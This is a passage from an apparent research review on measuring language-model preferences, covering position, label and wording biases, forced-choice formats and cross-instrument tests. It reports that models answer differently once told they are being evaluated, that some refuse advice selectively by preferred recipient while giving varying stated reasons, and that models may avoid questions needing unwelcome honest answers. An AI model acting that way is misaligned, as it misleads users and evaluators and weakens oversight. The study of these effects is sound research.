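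The preprint has not been peer reviewed. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek as affiliations, though nothing in its public record shows that these companies took part. It also states that fourteen of the AI systems gave informed consent. Its data are public, so other researchers can check the result. Until they do, the preprint is weak support for a conclusion that Anthropic's own figures already make plausible for Claude models.

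### Signs that the question is a test

People rarely ask an assistant to choose between two unrelated chores and reply with a single letter. A model may therefore treat a bare preference question as part of an evaluation and answer differently than it would in ordinary use.

Models do carry information that could support this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate evaluation prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. In all six models, the best probe scored a random evaluation prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time (chance is 50%). But evaluation prompts may also differ in style or subject, and a probe could pick up those differences even if the model had no representation of being tested. The result also doesn't show that the information affects the model's answers.

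*Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect directly while measuring how far models' own values bias their answers. The researchers began each prompt with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behavior. The measured bias fell for almost all the models shown, often by a large amount. Without the sentence, most models showed little or no sign in their reasoning that they suspected a test, although the published summaries of some models' reasoning may omit such remarks.

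The added sentence might have made the models more careful, as a request to be objective would, so the result doesn't prove that they behave differently when they detect a test on their own. But it does show that announcing a test can change what an experimenter is trying to measure. The standing instruction in Zheng and colleagues' NoContext baseline contained a similar announcement.

It is also unclear which features make a prompt look like a test. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) treated rubric-style headings and requests to show one's work as signs of evaluation, and requests for the answer alone as typical of real use. By that standard, adding "Answer only with (A) or (B)" makes a preference question look less like a test, even though the question asks for an artificial choice between chores.

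A content-free context can't remove such cues because they are in the question and the response format, which are the same in every condition. An experimenter could look for their effect by placing the choice inside a realistic request, such as one from a user who has time for only one of two chores and asks the model to pick one and do it. The request would add its own setting, so the experimenter would need several requests to tell whether a shift came from hiding the test or from the particular story.

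## Which other explanations of a choice survive a neutral context?

A neutral context changes only the text around the question. The order, labels and wording of the options can still influence the choice, and so can the set of permitted answers. Experimenters need other controls for these.

### Position

Suppose a model chooses option A in 80% of trials when A comes first and in 40% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives a content share of 60%. Half the difference gives a position effect of 20 points, which raises A's share when it comes first and lowers it when it comes second. An experimenter who always put A second would see only the 40% and conclude that the model prefers B.

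These figures also show that the content of the options affects the model's choice. If the model ignored the content and chose the first position at some fixed rate, A's two rates would add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies the same test to legal multiple-choice questions with the question removed. If a model ignored the content of the four options, its accuracies for the four positions of the correct answer would add up to 1. In one set of results, they added up to 1.427.

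The position term in the Bradley-Terry formula corrects for position in log-odds, which gives a slightly different figure, here 62%. Buchanan and Foster make an equivalent correction by presenting each pair of investments in both orders.

The estimate changes again if position decides some choices completely and has no effect on the rest. Suppose the 80% and 40% come from 100 pairs, each with one option of type A and one of type B. The model picks A in both orders for 40 pairs, B in both orders for 20, and whichever comes first for the other 40. A still wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, but it wins 67% of the 60 pairs that content decides. To find this out, the experimenter has to keep the results for each pair, not just the totals.

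Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, sorted the results of an earlier experiment this way. Models had chosen between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. In the 27 runs with suitable records, the order of the texts decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Leaving out those items changed the model-written text's share of choices by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The order bias also varied within a model, as GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same film comparison on the same day.

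Order effects can also look like a preference, and can make a model seem to dislike its own writing. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, almost 20 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions. Its choice depended on order in 72% of the items with its own descriptions, compared with 26% of the items with other models' descriptions, which pulled its score for its own descriptions toward 50%. When its choice depended on content, it chose its own descriptions 83% of the time, slightly more often than other models' descriptions.

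Some of the items that Żatuchin attributes to position may reflect chance. Each item usually had only two trials, and a model choosing at random would pick the same position twice half the time. Still, in 18 of the 27 runs, the model-written text won at a significantly different rate when it came first. Repeating identical prompts gives a better measure of chance. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested the model JEV on comparisons from political science. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, while repeating an identical request changed it in only 1.4%. JEV favored the second position in one study and had almost no average lean in the other, so order can affect individual pairs even when the average lean is small.

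Buchanan and Foster conclude that position bias emerges when options are nearly identical. When they offered two identical portfolios, GPT-4o chose one label more than 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58% to 42%. Yet after the correction for position, all twelve models favored portfolios with a higher return and lower risk.

A constant shift in log-odds would produce this pattern, because it changes the choice rate most when the options are nearly tied. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that judge answer quality. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports a similar result across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, where the share of answers that changed with the order tracked the models' uncertainty.

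Position can still matter a lot in real choices when a model splits almost evenly between identical options, because the model may also respond weakly to content. Llama 3.1 8B leans toward the first option by only about 0.33 in log-odds, but in Buchanan and Foster's fitted model an extra percentage point of expected return adds just 0.039. If the lean were equally large in real choices, being listed first would be worth about 8.5 percentage points of return.

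Counterbalancing works poorly when position determines almost every answer. The models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) chose the first letter about 95% of the time regardless of content, so counts of their answers contain little information about the options. The study therefore puts each of four options in each position once and adds up the log-probabilities of that option's letter. This recovers small differences that the sampled answers would hide. But the position effect cancels exactly only if each position gives the same bonus to every option.

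### Labels

When options are labeled A to D in order, D is always last. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times in 50 questions. It may have favored the letter D or the final position. *PageRecall* moved the options between positions while keeping the letters in order, then took a majority vote. This spreads the bias across the options but doesn't show whether the letter or the position causes it.

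To separate the effect of an option's position from that of its label, the experimenter has to change the labels independently of the order. Lin and colleagues gave the earlier options in a long list larger numbers than the later ones. The models' choices still shifted toward the start as the lists grew, which suggests a preference for early positions rather than small numbers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* also found that position mattered more than the label. However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that labels matter more, including a lean toward "A" in 43 models that persisted when researchers randomized the order of the options. If A was always the first label, though, that lean could also be a preference for the first position.

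The size of label effects also varies. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They tried five sets of answer symbols, including 1 to 5, A to E and x1 to x5. In almost all the models, changing the symbols or the instructions moved the answers more than paraphrasing the questionnaire items did. Llama models were especially sensitive to symbols and Qwen models to instructions. By contrast, Buchanan and Foster tried labelling their portfolios with random tokens and found no meaningful difference.

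With two chores, an experimenter can test the effects of both order and labels using four prompts, which combine the two orders with the two ways of assigning the letters. Removing the options' content, as in content-free calibration, can also detect a label bias, but the four prompts measure it with the real chores. The experimenter can also give each option a random identifier in every trial, so that no label consistently favors the same option.

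### Yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no question adds possible explanations for a choice. A model that answers yes to "Would you rather write metaphors than convert temperatures?" may prefer writing metaphors, but it may also favor the word "yes", the answer that comes first, or agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these influences in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using about 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action and, in separate trials, whether they opposed it.

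Let *p*<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model endorses the action when doing so requires a yes ("Do you approve?"), and *p*<sub>−</sub> the probability when it requires a no ("Do you oppose?"). Huang calculates

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here *z* measures the model's stance and *b* measures its bias. A model that consistently endorses the action has *p*<sub>+</sub> = *p*<sub>−</sub> = 1, so *z* is 1 and *b* is 0. A model that says no to both questions has *p*<sub>+</sub> = 0 and *p*<sub>−</sub> = 1, so *z* is 0 and *b* is −1.

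With reasoning turned off and "yes" ahead of "no" in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average *b* of −0.91, so it said no to almost everything. Huang's estimates imply that the figure was −0.49 with "no" first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the pull toward the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, is the pull toward whichever answer comes last.

Changing the order can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a tendency to affirm what the question proposes. Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and independently varied the question, the meaning of each label and the order. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no tendency to affirm (0.04, where 1 is the maximum). GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, had a large one (0.42), even though its yes-no bias was only −0.08. An aversion to the word "yes" may have cancelled the tendency to affirm, but this is uncertain because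 the two estimates come from different formats. An audit that only reversed the question would have rated Luna as one of the least biased models.

In Huang's tests, all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one bias with a 95% interval that excluded zero. That count is somewhat inflated because Huang tested several biases in each combination without adjusting for the number of tests, but the largest effects are too big to be explained this way. Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate lean toward "no" in every model they tested on yes-or-no questions with known answers. Their larger models usually gave more balanced answers, but neither size nor release date predicted the biases in Huang's newer set of models.

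The simplest way to keep a tendency to answer yes from affecting a preference experiment is to ask which task the model would rather do, so that neither answer is "yes". Huang also let models state their decisions in free text, which a separate model then classified. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with separate ratings of the two courses of action. Free text avoids labels and answer words, but the prompt must still describe the options in some order, so the experimenter needs to counterbalance that order.

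### The form of the options

Blumer and colleagues used a prompt with only a question, two items in brackets and an instruction to reply with one of them. The items were numbers below 1,000, common first names or invented city names. For each type, they asked each model about 200 pairs, in both orders and with 50 paraphrases of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons. The prompts had no added context that could have pushed the models toward either item, yet their choices followed regular patterns.

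Five models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time and chose prime numbers over other numbers 60% to 73% of the time. They also favored names that begin with a vowel, and they chose the name with the larger share of soft "bouba" sounds 53% to 62% of the time, although the sound effect wasn't significant in every model. The term comes from experiments in which people match the made-up word "bouba" to rounded shapes and "kiki" to spiky ones.

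A choice that stays the same under neutral text may not depend on what the options mean. If a model favors names that start with a vowel, it will keep choosing Olivia over Charlotte when the experimenter reverses the order, changes the labels or replaces one neutral passage with another.

Whether a surface effect counts as an error depends on the claim. Sound is a reasonable basis for choosing a baby's name, and it often appeared in the models' reasoning, along with cultural associations and modernity. But a choice based on sound would be poor evidence that a model enjoys one chore more than another.

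Surface form and meaning are also hard to separate when they occur together. Names that were more popular among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of their comparisons, so a model that appears to favor certain sounds may instead favor fashionable names. Among city names, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored ancient cities and disfavored names based on medieval trades. These choices could reflect the theme, the length or both, because the models tended to avoid longer city names, and the ancient cities include short names such as Rome and Troy, while the trades include "Blacksmith's Forge".

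Minimal pairs, which are options that differ in one feature and match as closely as possible in the rest, can help separate these explanations. "Constantinople" and "Mason's Quarry" have 14 characters each, so length can't explain a preference between them, though they still differ in familiarity and number of words. Blumer and colleagues built minimal pairs for numbers and first names and compared the results with predictions from their main data. The predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points for numbers and 8 for names.

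In the minimal pairs, being a multiple of 10 raised a number's win rate by 31 to 35 points. This doesn't fit the main data, where multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of the time. Other features of those numbers may have offset a strong preference for multiples of 10, or one of the reports may be wrong.

An experimenter can reword a chore without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "Write four one-sentence metaphors" with "Compose four metaphors, each a single sentence". A preference based on the task's meaning should persist. The experimenter can also change the meaning while barely changing the wording, by asking for forty metaphors instead of four. If the choice rate stays the same, the model probably isn't responding to the amount of work.

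### The wording of the question

The 50 paraphrases strengthened some of the preferences that Blumer and colleagues found and weakened or reversed others. Some of these changes are easy to understand. For example, when asked which item it "would put first", the model overwhelmingly chose the name that came first alphabetically. Others are harder to explain, such as the unusual results for "Please identify your preferred option among these two names."

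Wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in choices and had a significant effect in 12 of 14 combinations of model and item type. Both exceptions involved Gemini 3 Flash. Commands tended to produce a stronger lean toward the first option than other phrasings did, so an experimenter has to present the options in both orders with every paraphrase.

The consistency of a model's answers is a poor guide to which wording best measures its preferences. For an earlier dataset, Blumer and colleagues calculated the smallest share of the model's choices between numbers that they would have to reverse for all the choices to fit a single ranking. It was 0.2% for the question about which number the model would put first, and about a third for the question about which number it "personally" liked. The most consistent wording probably led the model to sort the numbers rather than say which it preferred.

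Averaging over paraphrases reduces the influence of any one wording, but the experimenter should also report the results for each paraphrase. An average of 50% could come from a model that has no preference under any wording, or from one whose preference reverses between wordings. The experimenter has to fix the set of paraphrases in advance, for the same reason as the neutral text.

### When the format forces a choice

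A two-option format produces a winner even if the model has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they would prioritize. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers in 48.2% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

"Equal preference" suggests indifference, whereas "depends" may be a sensible response to an abstract question about values. A model that almost always says "depends" might also have a response bias toward that answer. The high rates show that a forced choice can hide how often a model would decline to rank the options, but they don't show that models have no preferences.

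Mahajan and colleagues removed the neutral answers before ranking the values, then compared the rankings with the models' forced choices in realistic dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice and about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. The increase suggests that the remaining answers reflected stronger preferences. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

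Removing neutral answers also hides how common they were. Suppose a model chooses metaphors in 14% of trials, conversions in 6%, and "no preference" in the other 80%. With the neutral answers removed, metaphors make up 70% of the remaining choices, the same share as for a model that always chooses and picks metaphors in 70% of trials. The experimenter should report all three shares.

An indifference option can also affect the choice between the original two options, so it should have its own condition. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should have left the odds between those two unchanged. Instead, the average shift amounted to changing the odds by a factor of about 15 in Gemma 4 31B and 1.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. A "no preference" option may have a different effect because it isn't an inferior portfolio, but the experimenter can't assume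 that it has none.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, account for indifference in the analysis. They assume that the model makes a random choice with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, so that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

where θ is an option's score. A 70% choice rate might mean that the model never chooses at random and has a moderate preference. It might also mean that the model chooses at random half the time and picks the same option in 90% of the remaining trials. A single pair can't distinguish between these possibilities, but data on many pairs can help, because random choices prevent even the most lopsided pairs from approaching 100%.

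Chawla and colleagues also tested whether a model has a single preference ranking. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items, in both orders, with four question wordings and random identifiers. If a single scale with equal noise explains the choices, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, even when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately.

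In one case, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which person a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that such cycles arise because models switch between several orderings, each consistent in itself. They found that a mixture of such orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. But the orderings needn't represent competing values. OLMo 3 7B appeared to use nearly five to compare city populations, where there is a correct answer. Whatever the cause, an average score can describe an ordering that the model doesn't consistently follow.

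Each explanation requires its own control:

| Explanation of the choice | Does a neutral context address it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual cue | Yes, if the neutral text has no push of its own | Comparing the neutral text with the bare prompt and other neutral texts |
| Position | No | Presenting every pair in both orders, with repeats to measure chance |
| Label | No | Swapping labels independently of order, or assigning them at random |
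| Yes-no wording or a tendency to agree | No | Asking which option the model prefers, or varying the question, answer order and label meanings |
| Surface form of the options | No | Minimal pairs and paraphrased options |
| Wording of the question | No | Several paraphrases, with results for each |
| Forced answer | No | A separate condition that allows "no preference" |
| Several orderings instead of one | No | Testing for cycles within each wording and order |

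## Does a preference found under a neutral prompt show up elsewhere?

Suppose a model chooses the metaphors over the conversions in 80% of trials, and the result holds under every control for position, labels, wording and surrounding text. This result shows how the model answers one kind of question. If the model has a preference in the everyday sense, another way of measuring it should give a similar result, and the preference should also affect what the model does when nobody is asking about it.

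### Five instruments, one set of outcomes

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and the models fixed and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes all bear on the possible welfare of AI systems and include shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung tested eight models on every outcome with five instruments, five times each.

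One of the five instruments was the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*. In another, the model predicted a choice it was about to make, and in a third it stated an exchange rate between outcomes. The other two were games in which the model had to collect as many points as possible, but one option also carried a penalty, such as being shut down. Both games measured how severe the penalty had to be before the model stopped taking the points. One game described the severity in numbers and the other in words.

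The five scores have different units, so Hung put them on a common scale and then divided their variation by source.

| Source of variation | Share | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | The ranking that all models and instruments share |
| Model and outcome | 2.7% | What is distinctive about a model's ranking with every instrument |
| Instrument and outcome | 29.7% | Changes that an instrument makes to every model's ranking |
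| Model, instrument and outcome | 18.6% | Changes that an instrument makes to one model's ranking but not to the others |
| Repeats | 31.1% | Different answers to the same prompt |

If one model avoids criticism more than the others do on every instrument, that difference counts toward the 2.7%. If it avoids criticism more than the others in the forced choice but less in the games, the difference counts toward the 18.6%. Together, these two rows contain all the differences between the models' rankings, and the instrument-dependent row accounts for 87.6% of that total.

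Noise alone would produce some apparent dependence on the instrument, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed ranking and the instruments had no effect. The simulated figure averaged 27.8%, and 95% of the simulations were below 36.5%. In the real data, the figure stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that did not fit the verbal game well.

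The 87.6% concerns only differences between models, which were small here because the models' average rankings correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95. An experimenter studying a single model needs a different figure, which can be calculated from the same table. Leaving out the repeats, the part of a model's ranking that holds across instruments is 17.9 + 2.7 = 20.6, and the part that changes with the instrument is 29.7 + 18.6 = 48.3. So about 70% of a typical model's ranking depends on the instrument.

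Hung also calculated the reliability of the models' measured rankings, meaning the share of their variation that would reappear with a new set of instruments and repeats. It was 0.348 with five instruments and five repeats, and 0.051 with one instrument and one answer per question. Unlimited repeats with one instrument would raise it only to about 0.12. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. This projection assumes that new instruments would disagree as much as the existing ones do.

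Reliability also varied by outcome. It was 0.894 for human oversight, so the models differed on that outcome in much the same way whatever the instrument. It was zero for weight deletion, memory, reduced computing power and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. The instruments showed no stable difference between models on these outcomes, though models may still have preferences about them.

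The forced choice and the predicted choice gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two games correlated at 0.86. But the forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Agreement between two similar instruments therefore may not provide much independent evidence.

The games may also measure something other than preference. The model's instructions are to collect as many points as possible, so a model that never stops may just be following them. Hung also had to write part of the verbal game's scale and couldn't completely rule out having scored it backwards, which could explain the negative correlation.

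The study is limited partly because Hung carried it out alone during a research sprint. The analysis also excluded three of the eight models because it needed a score in every cell. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the scored questions, and every usable exchange rate it gave was exactly zero. Hermes 3 often ran out of tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B was missing only a few scores. Putting the scores on a common scale also removed any overall differences in how readily the models accepted or rejected everything.

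Each instrument had only one wording, so some of its effect could come from that wording. Hung also held the deployment context fixed, although Trhlik and colleagues had found that changing this context shifts exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47. Hung's study therefore can't show whether a text that leaves forced choices unchanged would also leave results in the games unchanged. An experimenter who adds an instrument has to retest the neutral text with it.

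### Advice that follows preferences

Preferences over outside organisations and causes have been more consistent. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 possible recipients of donations. They had each model choose between every pair of recipients, then rank 36 of them in a single answer. For every model, this ranking correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with the ranking from its pairwise choices.

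In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support. The resulting rankings correlated with the models' own preferences at between 0.94 and 0.98. This test closely resembles the original question, since both involve choosing between the same pairs. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to answer from their own preferences. In a stronger test, the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, and the amounts still correlated with their preferences at between 0.80 and 0.91.

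The models often refused to give advice, so for these tests the researchers had them begin their answers with a statement of compliance. In a run without that statement, all five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they liked less. A user would see only the refusal and couldn't know that it depended on the recipient. The models' stated reasons also varied with the recipient. Three of the models claimed that donating is a personal decision in 51% to 61% of their refusals for the least-liked quarter of recipients, compared with 96% to 99% for the most-liked quarter.

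### Work for a preferred cause

Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models worked better for recipients they preferred. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a named recipient. In two models, accuracy rose with preference (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64). In a third, the correlation was weaker and negative, and the other two showed no significant relationship.

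The effect was smaller than these correlations suggest. Each recipient's accuracy was an average over 9,427 questions, so even tiny differences could correlate strongly with the preference ranking. In the model with the 0.64 correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

On longer tasks that involved web searches, programming and computer security, the researchers compared only the five most preferred recipients with the five least preferred. They found no significant differences, but the test was too small to detect slight ones.

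Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for an effect on writing, where quality has more room to vary. They fitted a utility scale for each of seven models, covering outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals and adopting policies. The scales predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The main comparison paired a text written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the outcomes. The table shows how often the first condition in each comparison won, excluding ties.

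| Comparison | Wins for the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort or no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome or the ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

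The utility scales predicted choices well but had no detectable effect on writing quality. The result was the same when the models could reason before writing an essay.

The last row shows that the effort instruction easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models had room to improve. This partly answers the objection that no incentive could improve their work because they already write as well as they can. The high-ranked outcomes, however, did no better than the ordinary prompt. That prompt did promise something good, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, so Zhou and Ackerman also used a competition prompt that promised nothing, which serves as a neutral context for this test. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than the competition prompt.

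A narrower version of the objection remains plausible. Developers train models to give good answers whoever benefits, and this training could stop a preference from affecting effort without removing the preference. The effort instruction might still work because it changes what the user is asking for. After that instruction, the essays, abstracts and reports were longer and used rarer words.

Another possibility is that the models ignored the promised outcomes or didn't believe in them. The harmful outcomes, one of which was research into weapons aimed at ethnic groups, did lower the quality of the writing, so the models took at least some notice of them. But developers train models to avoid helping with such things, and that training could make a model write worse in response to harmful content even if it didn't believe that anyone would fund the project.

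Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes act as incentives. Their data support this for short writing tasks and the seven models they tested, which didn't include the latest frontier systems. The interval for the main comparison extends to 53.6%, so a small effect is still possible, perhaps comparable to the difference of a fraction of a percentage point that Slama and colleagues found in reading accuracy.

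### Making the model do what it chose

The models that Wang and colleagues tested had to do the work they chose, which a hypothetical choice doesn't require. The shorter and longer lists contained the same chore, so a preference for one chore over another couldn't explain the choice.

Most models chose the shorter list more often when the chore was tedious than when it was creative, even when the amount of output was the same, so they weren't only avoiding length. In the nine models that always reason before answering, this gap grew with general capability, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.58 in the nine models that didn't reason, which was not significant.

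Wang and colleagues also compared models' choices with what they write when asked to write whatever they like. The researchers used a language model to create questions that would produce similar texts. When the models had to choose which question to answer, they almost always picked one of these over a real question from Quora.

The free-writing questions may have won partly because of their style, which would make this result weaker evidence that two quite different measures agree. A language model wrote those questions, while people wrote the others. The models favored well-written questions in general, and Żatuchin's analysis found that models tend to favor model-written descriptions. Rewriting the Quora questions with the same language model would help separate style from subject.

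Some of the revealed preferences could affect users. Questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear scored 310 Elo points lower, which means the model would choose an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time. A model that can choose its own work might therefore avoid the questions where honesty matters most.

The study doesn't report a condition with the same choices but no task to perform, so we can't tell whether having to do the work changed the choices. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview included such a condition, and having to do the work seems to have made only a moderate difference there. It is also unclear whether a long list of conversions burdens the model in any way other than requiring more tokens.

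### Making the model pay

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first used open-ended prompts to find out what three Claude models liked to discuss. The answers varied with the wording, even though the prompts were neutral. Claude Opus 4 most often wrote about liminal spaces, such as empty places between one area and another, when told to talk about anything it liked, but it usually chose consciousness when asked what it would *most* like to talk about. The researchers combined the leading topics from three such prompts.

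Each model then entered a simulated building with four rooms of letters. One room had letters about the model's favorite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move between rooms and read what it liked. In a second condition, entering the favorite room cost 20 coins and entering the room with criticism cost 2. In a third, the favorite room paid 2 coins and the room with criticism paid 20. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table shows the percentage of the letters each model read that came from its favorite room. Reading evenly across the rooms would give 25%.

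| Model | No coins | Favorite room costs most | Favorite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Open-ended prompts produced a list of interests for all three models, but a model did not always act on its list. Opus 4's stated interests predicted its reading in all three conditions, though less strongly when coins were involved. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference without coins but lost most of it with them. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of its stated interests in the rooms.

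The coins are hard to interpret as a price because the models gave up very little by spending them. The coins bought only entry to the rooms, and nobody told the models what the coins were for. In the second condition, each model had 200 coins, enough to enter the favorite room ten times, and one payment allowed it to read as many letters there as it wanted. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have led an ordinary consumer to read almost nothing in the favorite room, but a consumer would have been giving up other goods by spending money there.

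The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with preferences. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 got stuck repeating actions. In the third condition, models earned coins for entering a room rather than for reading the letters, so some went in and out without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins this way in ten minutes. If models had earned coins for each letter they read, they would have had to choose between earning more coins and reading the letters they preferred.

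Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being, scored from 42 to 294. They repeated it with additions that should have made no difference, such as an instruction to put the answer in a code block, a dialogue between two strangers, or a dislike of cats. Opus 4 averaged 177.7 on the plain questionnaire, and every addition raised its average by 16 to 26 points. The code block instruction raised it to 204.0. Within each version, the scores varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. An experimenter who repeated only one version could therefore have mistaken the consistent scores for a stable trait.

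### What agreement and disagreement imply

The donation rankings persisted through a new response format, a request for advice and a division of money, whereas the welfare rankings changed when Hung switched from choices to games. A single forced-choice test would not have shown this difference. Nottingham, in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, quotes a distinction by Daniel Paleka that fits these results. Strong preferences persist across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing, while weak ones are statistical tendencies that appear in averages over many trials but flip under different conditions. A result from one neutral prompt could reflect either kind, however many trials it includes.

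A forced choice and a game may rank the same outcomes differently even after the same neutral text, and using that text doesn't show which ranking is right. Until there is an independent reason to trust one method over the other, it is safest to name the method when describing the result, as in "the model chose metaphors over conversions in a forced choice". The description should also include the scoring rule, because Mahajan and colleagues found that allowing neutral answers could greatly change how well two rankings matched.

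A preference's failure to predict other behavior matters more for some claims than for others. If an experimenter wants to know which tasks an AI agent will pick from a queue, the choice is the behavior being studied, so it matters little that preferred outcomes don't improve the agent's essays. If the claim is that the model wants something, or is better off when it gets it, the lack of extra effort is evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it, because training for helpfulness may keep effort constant.

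Agreement across tasks may also come from a single learned association. For example, a charity with a good reputation in the training data might win forced choices, receive more of the $100,000 and prompt fewer refusals. This agreement would be good evidence that the association is stable and affects advice, but much weaker evidence that the model cares what happens to the charity.

For the two chores, an experimenter could combine the better features of these designs by measuring how much extra work the model would accept to write the metaphors. The model would choose between twenty conversions and four metaphors, with the same neutral sentence as before, and would have to do whatever it chose. The experimenter would then add conversions to the metaphor option, first five, then ten, then twenty or more, until the model switched. Adding metaphors instead would be a poor way to make that option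 less attractive, because the reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' study tended to choose the longer version of creative tasks.

The experimenter would also make the same offers without requiring the work. If the model switched at the same point in both versions, requiring the chores would have made no difference to its choice. If it accepted thirty extra conversions when the work was hypothetical but only five when it had to do them, the original 80% would greatly overstate how much work the model would take on to write metaphors.

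## What does fixing the neutral prompt in advance add, and how is it done?

Many texts look neutral, and each may shift a model's choices a little. An experimenter who tries several and reports only one can make the model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Registering the text before collecting data prevents this, but it doesn't make the text neutral. The experimenter also has to decide in advance how to measure the choices, how large a shift would matter and what each result would mean.

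### Choosing among texts that all look neutral

Suppose a model has no preference between conversions and metaphors, and an experimenter writes 20 texts unrelated to either task. Each text shifts how often the model chooses metaphors, up or down, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the text most favorable to metaphors should raise their share by about 5.6 points. If the experimenter reports only that text, metaphors will win about 55.6% of the time. With 1,000 trials, that is 3.5 standard errors from an even split, which looks like strong evidence of a preference. An experimenter who wanted the opposite result could report only the least favorable text, with metaphors winning about 44.4% of the time.

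Trying just five texts would yield a shift of 3.5 points, nearly half the 7.5 points from trying a hundred. Repeating the experiment with the same text wouldn't expose the problem, because the text causes the shift and would cause it again.

Short trial runs add a second error. With 100 trials per text, the text that looks best will seem to shift the choice by 10.9 points on average, but only about 2.9 of those points come from the text. The rest is luck and should disappear in a new run.

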